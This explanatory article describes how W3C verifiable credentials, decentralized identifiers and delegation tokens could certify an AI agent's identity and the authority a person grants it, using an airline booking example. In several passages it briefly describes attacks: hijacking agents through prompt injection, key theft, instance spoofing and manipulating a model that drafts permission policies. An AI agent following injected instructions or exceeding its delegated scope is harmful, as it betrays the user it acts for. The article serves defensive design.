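# W3C Verifiable Credentials for AI Agents: Certifying Identity and Delegated Authority

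## How a verifiable credential works

A verifiable credential is the digital counterpart of a driving licence or degree certificate. It contains statements about a person or thing and a cryptographic signature that lets a computer check who made the statements and whether anyone has altered them since. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, maintains the format. The W3C's examples mostly concern graduates, drivers and employees, but researchers and companies now propose giving credentials to AI agents too, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks for a person.

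Suppose a program asks an airline's website to book a seat from Lisbon to Oslo for Maria Santos, a customer with a frequent-flyer account. The airline cannot tell which agent this is, because any script can use the name of a well-known assistant. It cannot tell whom the agent acts for, because knowing Maria's name and membership number is poor evidence that she sent it. It also cannot tell what the agent is allowed to do, since Maria might have approved only this flight, any flight under 300 euros, or nothing at all. If Maria gives the agent her password, the airline cannot distinguish the agent from her, and the agent can do everything she can do on the site.

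An agent ID identifies which running agent is calling and attaches information about it. A person uses a delegation credential to grant an agent specified powers, so the credential shows whom the agent acts for and what it may do. Both can use the mechanisms that W3C designed for diplomas and licences.

### The roles and a sample credential

W3C describes three main roles. An issuer makes claims about a subject and signs them. A holder keeps the resulting credential and presents it to a verifier, who checks it. For a degree, these are the university, the graduate and an employer. Subjects can be "human beings, animals, and things", so the model already covers AI agents. The holder is often the subject, but a parent can hold a child's credential, and a pet owner a pet's. An agent's operator might likewise keep the agent's credentials and keys in a store that the AI model cannot access.

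An issuer gives the holder a verifiable credential once, and the holder can then show it to any number of verifiers without the issuer's help. By contrast, when someone logs in to a website through a large platform, the platform takes part in every login and so learns about it.

Each claim has a subject, a property and a value, as in "Pat, alumnus of, Example University". A credential is a set of claims from one issuer plus information about the credential itself. The example below follows the version 2.0 format. The agent and its operator, Wayfarer Assistants, are fictional, and descriptions in parentheses stand in for web addresses.

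```json
{
  "@context": ["(address of W3C's version 2.0 vocabulary)",
               "(address of Wayfarer's own vocabulary)"],
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "AgentCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:web:wayfarer.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2026-12-31T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:web:wayfarer.example:agents:7f3a",
    "operator": "Wayfarer Assistants",
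    "task": "travel booking",
    "passedSecurityReview": true
  },
  "credentialStatus": {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "70003",
    "statusListCredential": "(address of Wayfarer's status list)"
  },
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "cryptosuite": "eddsa-jcs-2022",
    "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "verificationMethod": "did:web:wayfarer.example#key-1",
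    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
    "proofValue": "z4Kq...9tWm"
  }
}
```

A credential must have context, type, issuer and subject fields and some form of signature. The dates and the status entry are optional. The context links short names such as "operator" to published definitions, so that two systems do not use the same word with different meanings.

The strings that begin with "did" are decentralized identifiers, or DIDs. Software can resolve a DID to a document containing public keys, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the matching private keys. According to CADE Project's *W3C publishes candidate standard for decentralized digital identifiers*, W3C intends DIDs to reduce reliance on central identity providers and certificate authorities. How much they do so depends on the type of DID. The example uses "did:web", which keeps the document on an ordinary web domain,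 so whoever controls the domain controls the keys listed in the document. W3C does not require DIDs, and an issuer can use a plain web address instead.

### Checking the key and the signature

The request reaches the airline on 3 December with this credential attached. The airline's software first reads the issuer field, then resolves Wayfarer's DID to get its DID document and looks for "key-1" among the keys Wayfarer uses to make assertions. This check confirms that the key belongs to the issuer. Without it, a forger could name Wayfarer in the issuer field, point the proof to the forger's own key, and produce a signature that verifies.

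The next step depends on how the issuer attached the signature. An embedded proof, as in the example, is a field inside the credential. It leaves the credential readable as ordinary JSON, the common text format for structured data, but the software must then handle files that differ in spacing or field order and still mean the same thing. With an enveloping proof, the software packs a header, the credential and the signature into a single token, usually in one of the JOSE or COSE formats from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). This token preserves the exact bytes that the issuer signed.

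Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1*, describe how embedded proofs deal with this. The issuer's software first rewrites the credential in a canonical form, which removes such accidental differences. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. It does the same for the proof's own details, such as its date, purpose and key reference, and signs the two fingerprints joined together:

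signature = Sign(private key, H(proof details) ‖ H(credential))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The airline repeats the rewriting and hashing on the copy it received, then uses Wayfarer's public key to test the signature against the result. If someone has changed the operator's name or moved the expiry date to 2027, the hash will be different and the check will fail. The signature also covers the proof details, so changing the proof's stated purpose makes the check fail too.

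### Dates, revocation and privacy

The airline then checks whether the current time falls between the two validity dates. Under the W3C standard, a credential without dates is valid indefinitely, so an issuer who omits them can invalidate the credential only by revoking it.

Suppose that on 2 December Wayfarer discovers that a thief has copied the agent's private key. Wayfarer cannot recall every copy of the credential, but it can publish the fact that the credential no longer counts. Longley, Sporny and Steele (2025), in *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, define a compact way to do so. The issuer keeps a long row of bits, one for each credential, where 0 means that the credential stands and 1 means that the issuer has revoked it. A toy list of sixteen might read:

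0000 1000 0100 0000

Positions 4 and 9, counting from zero at the left, hold a 1, so the issuer has revoked those two credentials. A verifier checking credential 5 finds a 0 and continues the verification.

Real lists have at least 131,072 positions, or 16,384 bytes. The sample credential has index 70,003. Since 70,003 = 8 × 8,750 + 3, the airline reads the fourth bit of byte 8,750, counting bytes from zero. The list is almost all zeros, so it compresses very well. In an example from Longley and colleagues, a full-size list with two revocations shrinks to 135 bytes. The list is itself a signed credential, so the airline checks its signature too.

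The list is this long to protect privacy. If every credential had its own status page, the issuer could see from each visit which holder was dealing with which verifier, and when. In an example from Longley and colleagues, a licensing office learns each time a driver shows a licence at a bar. With an agent's credential, the operator could reconstruct the customer's bookings and purchases from the lookups. With a shared list, Wayfarer can see only that the airline requested the whole list. The airline can also keep a copy for a while, fetch one from a third party's server, or accept a recent signed copy from the agent.

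The protection has limits. If Wayfarer has issued only 200 credentials, the customer's credential is hidden among only those 200, however many empty positions the list contains. A dishonest issuer can defeat the scheme by giving each credential its own list. Stored copies also make checks less safe. If the airline fetched the list on 1 December and has not refreshed it, it will still find a 0 at position 70,003 and accept the thief. A verifier that handles valuable transactions will want fresher copies.

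### Proof of possession and selective disclosure

So far the airline has only checked a file, and files are easy to copy. Another program could have obtained the credential from a website that failed to protect it, then sent it to the airline. The airline therefore requires proof of possession. It sends a new random number, and the agent's software signs it with the private key that belongs to the credential's subject. Because the number changes each time, an eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded answer.

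In W3C's model, the holder normally sends the answer in a verifiable presentation, a short-lived package that contains one or more credentials and the holder's signature. W3C advises holders to tie each presentation to a challenge from the verifier. It also cautions that a verifier cannot generally assume that a presentation and the credentials inside it belong together. A thief can put a stolen credential in a presentation and sign the package with their own key. The airline must therefore check that the issuer associated the signing key with the agent.

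W3C's *Verifiable Credential Confidence Methods v1.0* (2026), still a draft, describes ways for an issuer to record that association. The issuer can write the subject's public key directly into the credential. This fixes the key, so replacing it requires a new credential. Alternatively, the issuer can refer to the subject's DID, and the verifier looks up whichever keys are current. The sample credential's subject has a DID on Wayfarer's own domain, so Wayfarer could replace the agent's key at any time without invalidating the credential. The draft also allows a photograph of the subject's face, but an agent has to rely on keys. A successful challenge shows that whatever responded controls the key, but it doesn't show that the same program is still using it.

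A credential may also contain more than a particular verifier needs. If Wayfarer had included the customer's account number, the airline would have no use for it. Selective disclosure lets the holder withhold some claims without breaking the issuer's signature. In SD-JWT, a signed token format from the IETF, the issuer replaces each hideable claim with a hash computed from the claim and a random value, then signs the hashes. To reveal a claim, the holder sends it with its random value, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it is among the signed ones. Without the random value, a verifier could uncover a hidden claim by hashing each possible answer, which is easy when the claim can only be true or false.

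The same issuer signature appears in every SD-JWT presentation, so two verifiers who compare presentations can recognise the same credential. The BBS signature scheme avoids this. The holder uses the issuer's signature to compute a new proof for the chosen claims and never reveals the signature itself. This prevents linking only if the disclosed claims contain no unique identifier, such as a status list index. Longley and colleagues therefore urge issuers to let holders hide the status entry where they should stay unrecognised. A verifier may still insist on seeing the entry, because it cannot check for revocation without it. The holder of the sample credential cannot hide individual claims, because its cryptosuite signs the whole document at once.

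### Trusting the issuer

If all of these checks succeed, the airline knows that whoever controls the agent's key presented an unaltered credential from whoever controls wayfarer.example, and that Wayfarer had not revoked the credential when it published the status list. W3C calls this "verification" and uses "validation" for the verifier's decision to rely on the claims. It cautions that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein."

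The sample credential contains two different claims under one signature. The first is that Wayfarer operates agent 7f3a. Wayfarer is well placed to know this and accepts some responsibility for the agent by signing, so an airline that has heard of Wayfarer could reasonably believe it. The second is that the agent passed a security review. Wayfarer is vouching for its own product here, so the airline might ignore the claim or ask for a credential from an independent auditor. The cryptographic proof is equally strong for both claims. A fraudster could also quickly register a similar-looking domain, generate keys and issue a technically valid credential about a malicious agent.

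In *Recognized Entities v1.0*, another W3C draft, Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues (2026) propose a way to search for a further credential that could settle whether Wayfarer deserves trust. Each verifier keeps a list of issuers it already recognises. If Wayfarer is not on the airline's list, the software follows a link in the credential's issuer field to a second credential, say from a travel trade association, which names the organisations the association recognises. The software verifies this second credential, confirms that it names Wayfarer, and checks whether the airline recognises the association. If not, the software repeats the process one level up until it finds an issuer the airline recognises or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

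This saves the airline from knowing every operator of every agent. But the search succeeds only if it reaches a name that someone at the airline chose beforehand, so the airline still has to decide whom to trust, only further up the chain. Jeyakumar and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong, including a verifier configuring the wrong authority as its starting point or reading a recognition more broadly than its publisher intended. The airline also has to choose a policy that fits what is at stake, because checking signatures doesn't determine one. For example, an airline might let a barely known operator's agent hold a refundable seat for an hour but not let the agent spend 40,000 miles.

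### From version 1.0 to the 2026 drafts

W3C documents usually advance from Working Draft to Candidate Recommendation, when implementers test them, and finally to Recommendation, W3C's term for a finished standard. Version 1.0 of the data model became a Recommendation in 2019, and version 2.0 followed on 15 May 2025 (van der Hiel, 2025). Version 2.0 came as a family of seven Recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*. They cover the data model, enveloping proofs, the general design of embedded proofs, two sets of signature algorithms for embedded proofs, the documents that hold public keys, and status lists. The BBS document was still a Candidate Recommendation in August 2026, and Alkhraishi and colleagues explain that it has to wait until the IETF finalises the underlying signature scheme.

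W3C published the first public draft of version 2.1 of the data model on 9 April 2026 (Herman, 2026). It is still a Working Draft, and version 2.0 remains the standard. The new revision cycle also includes draft algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Alkhraishi and colleagues see a small but meaningful probability that such computers will break the current elliptic-curve signatures by the early 2030s. An agent credential that expires within a month is easier to move to new algorithms than a diploma meant to last a lifetime.

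The draft on confidence methods, first published on 30 October 2025, would standardise the link between a presenter and a credential's subject. W3C labels the latest version, a Working Draft dated 22 October 2026, experimental and "not fit for production deployment". An operator that wants proof of possession today can use the signed presentations in version 2.0, but the operator and verifier must agree separately on a rule for identifying the agent's key.

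Recognized Entities has moved faster. Jeyakumar and colleagues published the first public draft on 12 May 2026, and the most recent Working Draft is from 15 November. Two days later, W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web specifications, closed its review with the verdict "satisfied with concerns". One concern, in W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026), is that the draft does not clearly separate recognising an organisation as legitimate from recognising it as authorised to do something specific, such as issue a certain type of credential. This matters directly to the airline, because a trade association might recognise Wayfarer as a genuine company but have no view on whether its statements about its agents are reliable. Manu Sporny, one of the draft's editors, agreed on 20 November that the text needs to change, and said that the working group planned to advance the draft to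 Candidate Recommendation in early December 2026.

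## Certifying which agent is acting and what is known about it

Before anyone can vouch for an agent, they have to settle what counts as one agent. It could be the AI model, which may serve millions of people at once, the product that Wayfarer has built on the model, or the single running copy that is trying to book Maria's flight. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each running copy, called an instance. Later designs for agent IDs build on this proposal.

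### An ID for each instance

Chan and colleagues define an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, roughly one chat session. They chose this level because two copies of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions, or if an attacker hijacks one by planting instructions in a web page it reads (prompt injection). If an agent floods a discussion forum with spam, the forum's owner needs to tell Wayfarer which session to stop. An API key, the code software uses to log in to a service, is little help here because it usually identifies a customer at one service and cannot link the same agent's behaviour across several.

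An ID in this proposal consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier might combine a name for the system with a name for the instance, as in "wayfarer-travel:7f3a". The attributes are any information that could help someone decide how to deal with the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with a system card (the developer's document on what a system can do and how it performed in tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. These related IDs would help if, for example, a user set up an agent to make scam phone calls and the agent created sub-agents at several AI companies to share the work. If each sub-agent's ID linked to the original agent, an investigator who traced one call could find the other sub-agents.

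Because software is easy to copy, the proposal also needs rules for when an agent counts as new. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, the two branches can behave independently, so each should get its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. A saved session that the user reopens should keep its old ID, since its past incidents are still relevant. These links are easy to evade, because a user can paste an old conversation into a new session and the operator will see a new agent with a clean record.

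Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an attacker could abuse such IDs. Each corresponds to a check from the airline example.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Defence suggested by Chan and colleagues | Matching credential feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Changes a genuine ID on its way to the airline | An encrypted connection | The issuer's signature over the contents |
| ID spoofing | Writes a false ID and attributes it to Wayfarer | A digital signature by the ID's author | Confirmation that the signing key belongs to the issuer |
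| Instance spoofing | Uses a genuine Wayfarer ID for a different agent | Cryptographic binding of the ID to the agent's outputs | Proof of possession of the agent's key |

The first two defences are standard cryptography and work as well for agents as for diplomas. Instance spoofing is harder to prevent. Proof of possession stops an attacker who has copied only the credential, but not one who has also copied the private key.

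### Identity binding, certification and IDs

A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) described three kinds of infrastructure for attribution, which means linking actions and information to particular agents, their users or others. Identity binding authenticates a person or company that the law can hold responsible and links the agent or its actions to them. Certification covers making, checking and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. An agent ID is a unique identifier for an instance of an agent, to which others can attach certificates and bound identities.

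The division is useful because different parties know different things. A bank can confirm who Maria is but knows nothing about Wayfarer's software. A security auditor may have tested the software without knowing who uses it. The airline may also need only some of this information. For example, to resolve a disputed booking, it needs to know who is responsible, which a certificate about the agent's tools would not show.

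In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues mention verifiable credentials only in a research question about how existing infrastructure of this kind could support certification. They do not offer a finished design for certification. Two of their other open questions are how anyone can verify that a certificate corresponds to the instance they are dealing with, and when an issuer should revoke a certificate. Most of the technical work since then concerns these two questions.

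### What a key leaves open

A correct answer to the airline's challenge shows only that whatever responded controls the agent's key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes two problems that this check does not catch. An operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent under one credential, for instance to cast hundreds of votes in a reputation system. An attacker can also take over a genuine agent through prompt injection, which leaves the key, the credential and the model unchanged but makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The paper concludes that current methods authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity but not its content, meaning the model, its instructions and its intent.

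A credential can also become outdated. After the issuer examines an agent, the operator may replace its model, rewrite its instructions or add to its memory. The W3C format has expiry dates and revocation for such cases, but an issuer can revoke a credential only if it learns of the change.

### AgentDID

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines W3C credentials with a live check of the agent's state. In this system, whoever sets up an agent registers a DID with two key pairs for it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The administrative key can change the DID document, and the operational key signs everyday messages. A thief who steals only the operational key can impersonate the agent until the owner replaces that key, but cannot take over the DID document.

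The issuer tests the agent's claims before signing them. It checks which language model the agent uses by sending the agent a new prompt and searching the answer for a watermark, a hidden pattern that some models leave in their text and anyone can detect with public information. It calls each tool the agent claims to have. It also runs standard benchmarks and writes the scores into the credential, with a link to the full test report.

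When two agents meet, one sends a random number and the other returns a signed presentation, much as in the airline example. Two further checks follow:

- The readiness probe is a small task with new inputs and a time limit. In the paper's example, the agent must summarise a passage, look up the current date and compute a hash of the passage. A correct answer shows that the agent is online, can follow instructions and has working tools.
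- In the context check, both agents compute a hash of their conversation so far, and the agent under examination signs its result. If the hashes differ, the two agents no longer have the same record of the conversation, perhaps because one of them has restarted.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on Sepolia, a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain, with agents based on Alibaba's Qwen models. They registered identities 100 times in a row. A registration took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices on the main Ethereum network. They also ran the whole procedure with between 1 and 50 pairs of agents at once. It took about 13.5 seconds however many pairs were running, and the number of checks completed per second rose from 0.07 to 3.25. The identity check took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The readiness probe took about as long, mostly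 because of the language model, and the context check took less than a second.

Thirteen seconds is tolerable for a flight booking, and an identifier that doesn't depend on a blockchain would probably reduce it. But 50 pairs is a small test for a system meant to serve millions of agents. The experiments measured only speed and cost, and Xu and colleagues did not test the system against attacks. They offer a mathematical proof of its security, which assumes that whoever registers the agent and whoever issues its credentials both act correctly.

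The live checks also leave much of the agent unexamined. The watermark test happens only when the issuer creates the credential. If Wayfarer switches to a cheaper model the next day, the credential still verifies, and the cheaper model can probably summarise a passage too. An agent could also forward the probe to a more capable agent and sign its answer. The context check covers only the conversation that both sides have seen, not the agent's private instructions, its memory or the web pages it has read elsewhere, where an attacker would normally plant a prompt injection.

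### Putting the model or program into the identity

Another approach, from *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), is to include a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's ID. If someone alters the model, its hash no longer matches the one in the ID.

The airline cannot compute the new hash, because it sees only the agent's messages and the model runs on a server it cannot inspect. So the hash by itself is just another claim by the operator about which model it uses. A model hash also cannot distinguish between copies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents from the same release, which share a hash. The paper's design therefore records the hash alongside the agent's own DID and its owner's. Huang and colleagues give each copy a new ID with a link to its parent.

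Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, replace the operator's word with a proof. Their system, BAID, uses a cryptographic commitment to the agent's program as its identifier. A commitment works like a hash in that it fixes the program without revealing it. When the agent authenticates, its software runs the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof along with the result. The verifier then computes

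Verify(vk, C, x, y, π) = accept or reject

where vk is a public verification key, C the commitment to the program, x the public input, y the output and π the proof. The verifier accepts only if the committed program really did produce y from x, possibly with some private input that stays hidden. Lin and colleagues report that verification takes milliseconds. BAID also includes a biometric check that the registered owner is operating the agent.

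This is much stronger evidence than a bare hash, but it concerns the program and not necessarily the model. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) points out that BAID does not tie an agent's identity to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Many agents are fairly simple programs that send prompts to a model on another company's computers. A proof that such a program ran correctly would be valid whichever model answered. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* instead proposes generating the weights from the agent's private key, so that a change to either breaks the match. But anyone who steals the key can then generate the same weights. The method also doesn't suit an agent that uses an existing commercial model, because its weights come from training.

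Hardware offers a third kind of evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can sign a measurement of the code loaded into it, which is called attestation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends attestation because an agent can present a valid DID while running a compromised model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how attestation could support certification. An auditor examines the code and signs a report containing its hash, and the processor later confirms that code with this hash is running. The airline then knows it is dealing with the audited code, even if Wayfarer keeps the code secret.

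Hardware attestation has gaps. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing, and trusted hardware is usually unavailable when an agent uses a cloud-hosted model. The paper's fallback is to rerun the declared model on recorded inputs and compare the answers, which gives weaker evidence because language models often answer the same prompt differently. Attestation also doesn't reveal when an attacker has hijacked the agent through its inputs, because the approved code is still running.

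### Claims that verify but mislead

Even a perfect link between a credential and an agent would not show that the credential's claims are true. Chan and colleagues distinguish verifiability from accuracy in their 2024 paper. Their example is that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the original release. An ID that linked to this card could have passed every check and still described an older system.

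One remedy is to state in advance which changes cancel a claim. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, proposes a signed profile for each agent a bank deploys. The profile specifies what the agent may do, where, with how much autonomy and under which controls. In one example, an agent that handles problem payments may read records, draft messages and write internal notes, but may not move money or contact customers. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. The agent can keep its identity and history in the meantime, an advantage over designs in which any change to the model creates a new identity.

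The profile also records who tested the agent. At the first level the bank only describes its agent, at the second the bank runs its own tests, and at the third an independent assessor runs them. By contrast, the sample credential in the airline example records only that the agent passed a security review, so the airline can't tell what kind of review it was.

For some properties, no adequate test exists. An airline might want a certificate that an agent will never break a safety rule, but Chan and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that even useful bounds on this may be hard to provide. They warn that certificates for such properties could create a false sense of security, and advise certifiers to claim only what they can feasibly know. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives an example of a more limited claim. For each response, trusted hardware signs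 a statement that a particular open-source safety filter processed the exchange. A user can check this without seeing the developer's private agent, but it shows only that the filter ran, not that the response is safe.

Certifiers can also fail. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe (later TrustArc), which awarded privacy seals to websites. It claimed to verify their privacy policies but often did not. In a 2009 study they cite, Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. The likely explanation is adverse selection: a dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a site people already trust, and lax checks let it through. Dubious agents would have the same incentive. Cryptography would not have solved this problem, since TRUSTe could have digitally signed the undeserved seals too. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing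 certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

### Surveillance and exclusion

An ID that makes an agent traceable can make its user traceable too. If Maria's agent shows the same ID to an airline, a pharmacy and a political news site, the three can combine their records. Chan and colleagues compare this to the way cookies track people across websites. They add that timestamps in an incident report may identify a user even if the ID contains no name, and that a government could force an operator to reveal whose agent it was. Selective disclosure solves only part of the problem. Otsuka and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs can hide what a credential contains, but not when an agent used it or who checked it.

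One reply is that responsibility doesn't require public names. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) present a more specific version, which came out of a workshop with 25 participants in August 2026. A registry would record who is responsible for each agent and issue a pseudonym that works like a licence plate. A business could ignore the pseudonym, confirm that it exists or, for a risky transaction, request more information about the agent. Sensitive data could stay with a neutral third party, which would release it only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm.

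The pseudonyms are "pairwise", which in existing login systems means that each website sees a different identifier for the same user. This would prevent the airline and the pharmacy from matching their records. It would also prevent them from noticing that the same agent had misbehaved at both, although detecting this was one of the original reasons for agent IDs. Only the registry could connect the two incidents, so it would become a valuable target for hackers and governments. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be allowed to request identities from an intermediary, and under what conditions.

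The other main objection is that IDs will exclude people. Large companies can afford staff and software to manage credentials, while hobbyists and small open-source projects often cannot. Otsuka and colleagues argue that if websites block every agent without an ID, they will select for resources rather than trustworthiness. Otsuka and colleagues also expect blocked users to move to unmonitored channels, which would make oversight harder.

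Chan and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2024 and recommended only limited experiments. They would focus ID requirements on services with large effects, such as big financial transactions and contact with humans. Agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with a limit on their number of requests. An airline, for example, could let any agent search for flights but ask for an ID before a large purchase. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. They acknowledge that optional IDs could become hard to refuse if most agents deal only with agents that have them.

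## Delegating authority from a person to an agent

An agent ID can show the airline which agent is calling and who runs it, but the airline still needs evidence that Maria sent the agent and allowed it to buy this ticket. Websites already solve a simpler version of this problem with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service use part of a person's account at another without learning the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of a traveller who lets an online calendar read her itinerary from an airline. Once she approves, the calendar receives an access token, which the airline accepts for that purpose even when she is offline. OpenID Connect adds login to OAuth. An OpenID provider, such as Google, checks who a person is and issues an ID token, a signed statement about them that other websites can rely on.

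### The delegation token

South and colleagues extend these standards to agents. Maria logs in to her OpenID provider and gets her usual ID token. She then registers Wayfarer's agent with the provider, so that others can ask the provider about it later. Wayfarer could do this for her in the background when it creates the agent. Finally, she signs a new kind of token, a delegation token, which authorises the agent to act for her. The agent now has three tokens:

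- The user's ID token shows who Maria is, as in any ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long.

In the notation of the earlier signature example, the delegation token looks roughly like this:

delegation token = Sign(Maria's key, H(user's ID token) ‖ H(agent-ID token) ‖ scope ‖ expiry)

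The two hashes stop anyone from transferring Maria's permission to another agent or attaching it to another customer. The airline verifies all three tokens, confirms that the references match, and compares the requested booking with the scope. Unlike an ordinary login, this method requires Maria to have a signing key or software that keeps one for her.

The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper with South as lead author, contrasts delegation with impersonation, in which the agent logs in as Maria. With delegation, the token names both Maria and the agent, so the airline's logs show who authorised the booking and which agent made it.

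### Where W3C credentials come in

In the main design from South and colleagues, W3C credentials are optional. The agent can carry one that contains or refers to Maria's ID token and the delegation token, and show it to websites or other agents. Anyone who receives it can still verify both tokens with the OpenID provider.

Credentials could also replace the tokens. Maria would then issue a delegation credential directly, and software could derive an OpenID-compatible credential from it for websites that expect one. South and colleagues consider this feasible but leave the details to future work.

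Verifiable credentials and OpenID Connect each have advantages for delegation. With credentials, Maria's agent could deal with the airline directly and disclose only the necessary claims. With OpenID Connect, the provider can record where the agent goes, as any login platform can, and the agent may need to sign in to each service separately. But OpenID Connect has mature software for refreshing expired tokens, revoking them, and restricting each one to a particular audience, so that a hotel can't reuse a token meant for the airline. Developers would have to rebuild much of this for credentials.

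South and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid in which OpenID Connect handles the login and the agent-ID token contains a W3C credential with richer information, such as a regulator's endorsement. An airline that supports only OpenID Connect can ignore the credential. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, argues that AI governance should prioritise delegation infrastructure of this kind.

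*Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed hybrid. It is an unfinished IETF draft by employees of Cisco, Amazon Web Services and two smaller companies. Each agent uses a web address as its OAuth identifier. The airline's server uses that address to fetch a file containing a W3C credential and a link to the keys for checking it. The server verifies the credential and checks that its issuer is on the airline's list of trusted organisations.

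Diaconu and colleagues think ordinary OAuth, without verifiable credentials, can be enough for non-sensitive work inside one organisation. The OpenID Foundation's white paper similarly concludes that existing tools work well for an agent that uses several services within one company, but poorly when agents cross company boundaries or delegate to other agents.

### Turning an instruction into enforceable limits

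Maria might tell her agent to book a reasonable flight to Oslo and stay out of her private email. A human assistant would probably know what she meant, but an airline or email server needs something more exact, because it cannot check whether a flight is "reasonable" or an email "private" without interpreting the words.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as files, accounts and tools. Resources are easier to list, so conventional software can enforce limits on them with fixed rules. If the email server gives the agent no access to a folder, an attacker who tricks the AI model still can't make it read that folder. South and colleagues therefore want security to be enforced through structured resource limits. They think limits in natural language can guide the agent but are too ambiguous and too easy to subvert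 for security. But structured rules can be long, differ from one system to the next, and fit open-ended tasks badly. For example, an agent can't tell from a rule allowing payments to an airline whether Maria would accept two stopovers.

Most people will not write such rules themselves, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft them. In their example, a user allows an agent to read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model finds the matching directories and writes a rule that allows access to them and blocks "financials2023". The user reviews the rule, corrects it if necessary, and approves it.

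The model drafting the policy might overlook a financial folder with an uninformative name, and the user might not notice, especially if the policy runs to several pages. The policy can also go out of date, since a rule that blocks only the 2023 folder won't cover a "financials2024" folder added later. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model draft a broader policy than the user intended. Drafting the policy outside the agent's normal session reduces this risk, but attackers can still target the drafting model. When another company's server has to apply the policy, the user depends on that company to do it properly.

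Asking the user to confirm each action would avoid some of these errors, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. The OpenID Foundation's white paper gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget and makes hundreds of changes within seconds. The paper suggests that the user approve a policy in advance and confirm only unusual or risky actions. An OpenID standard lets the agent send a confirmation request to the user's phone and continue with other work while it waits.

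### Chains of delegation

Wayfarer's agent may not do all the work itself. Suppose Maria lets it spend $500 on her trip, and it hires a specialised flight agent, which in turn hires a booking agent:

| Grant | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria to Wayfarer's agent | Search, book flights, book hotels | $500 | 6 December, 18:00 |
| Wayfarer's agent to flight agent | Search, book flights | $400 | 5 December, 18:00 |
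| Flight agent to booking agent | Book flights, book hotels | $250 | 7 December, 12:00 |

The booking agent has only the authority that every link allows. The permitted actions are the intersection of the three sets, the spending limit is the smallest amount, and the authority ends at the earliest expiry:

actions = {search, flights, hotels} ∩ {search, flights} ∩ {flights, hotels} = {flights}

limit = min($500, $400, $250) = $250

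expiry = 5 December, 18:00

The flight agent included hotels and a later date in its grant, but it could not pass on authority it did not have. Diaconu and colleagues add three more terms to the intersection: the permissions the delegating agent may pass on, what the receiving agent's own credential allows, and the policy of the organisation that receives the request. If the airline accepts at most $200 from unfamiliar agents, the booking agent can spend at most $200 there.

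An agent can narrow a grant online, by asking an authorisation server for a new token with fewer permissions, or offline, by adding its own signed restriction to the token it already holds. The online method keeps control in one place but adds a delay and requires a server that every party accepts. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a system that uses the offline method. Each signed restriction becomes a link in a chain, which names the next agent and may only reduce the permissions. A verifier rejects the whole chain if any link widens them. Each link adds about 340 to 380 bytes, and verification takes less than a millisecond even with five links. In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attacks, which included forged and expired tokens and attempts to use tools outside the grant.

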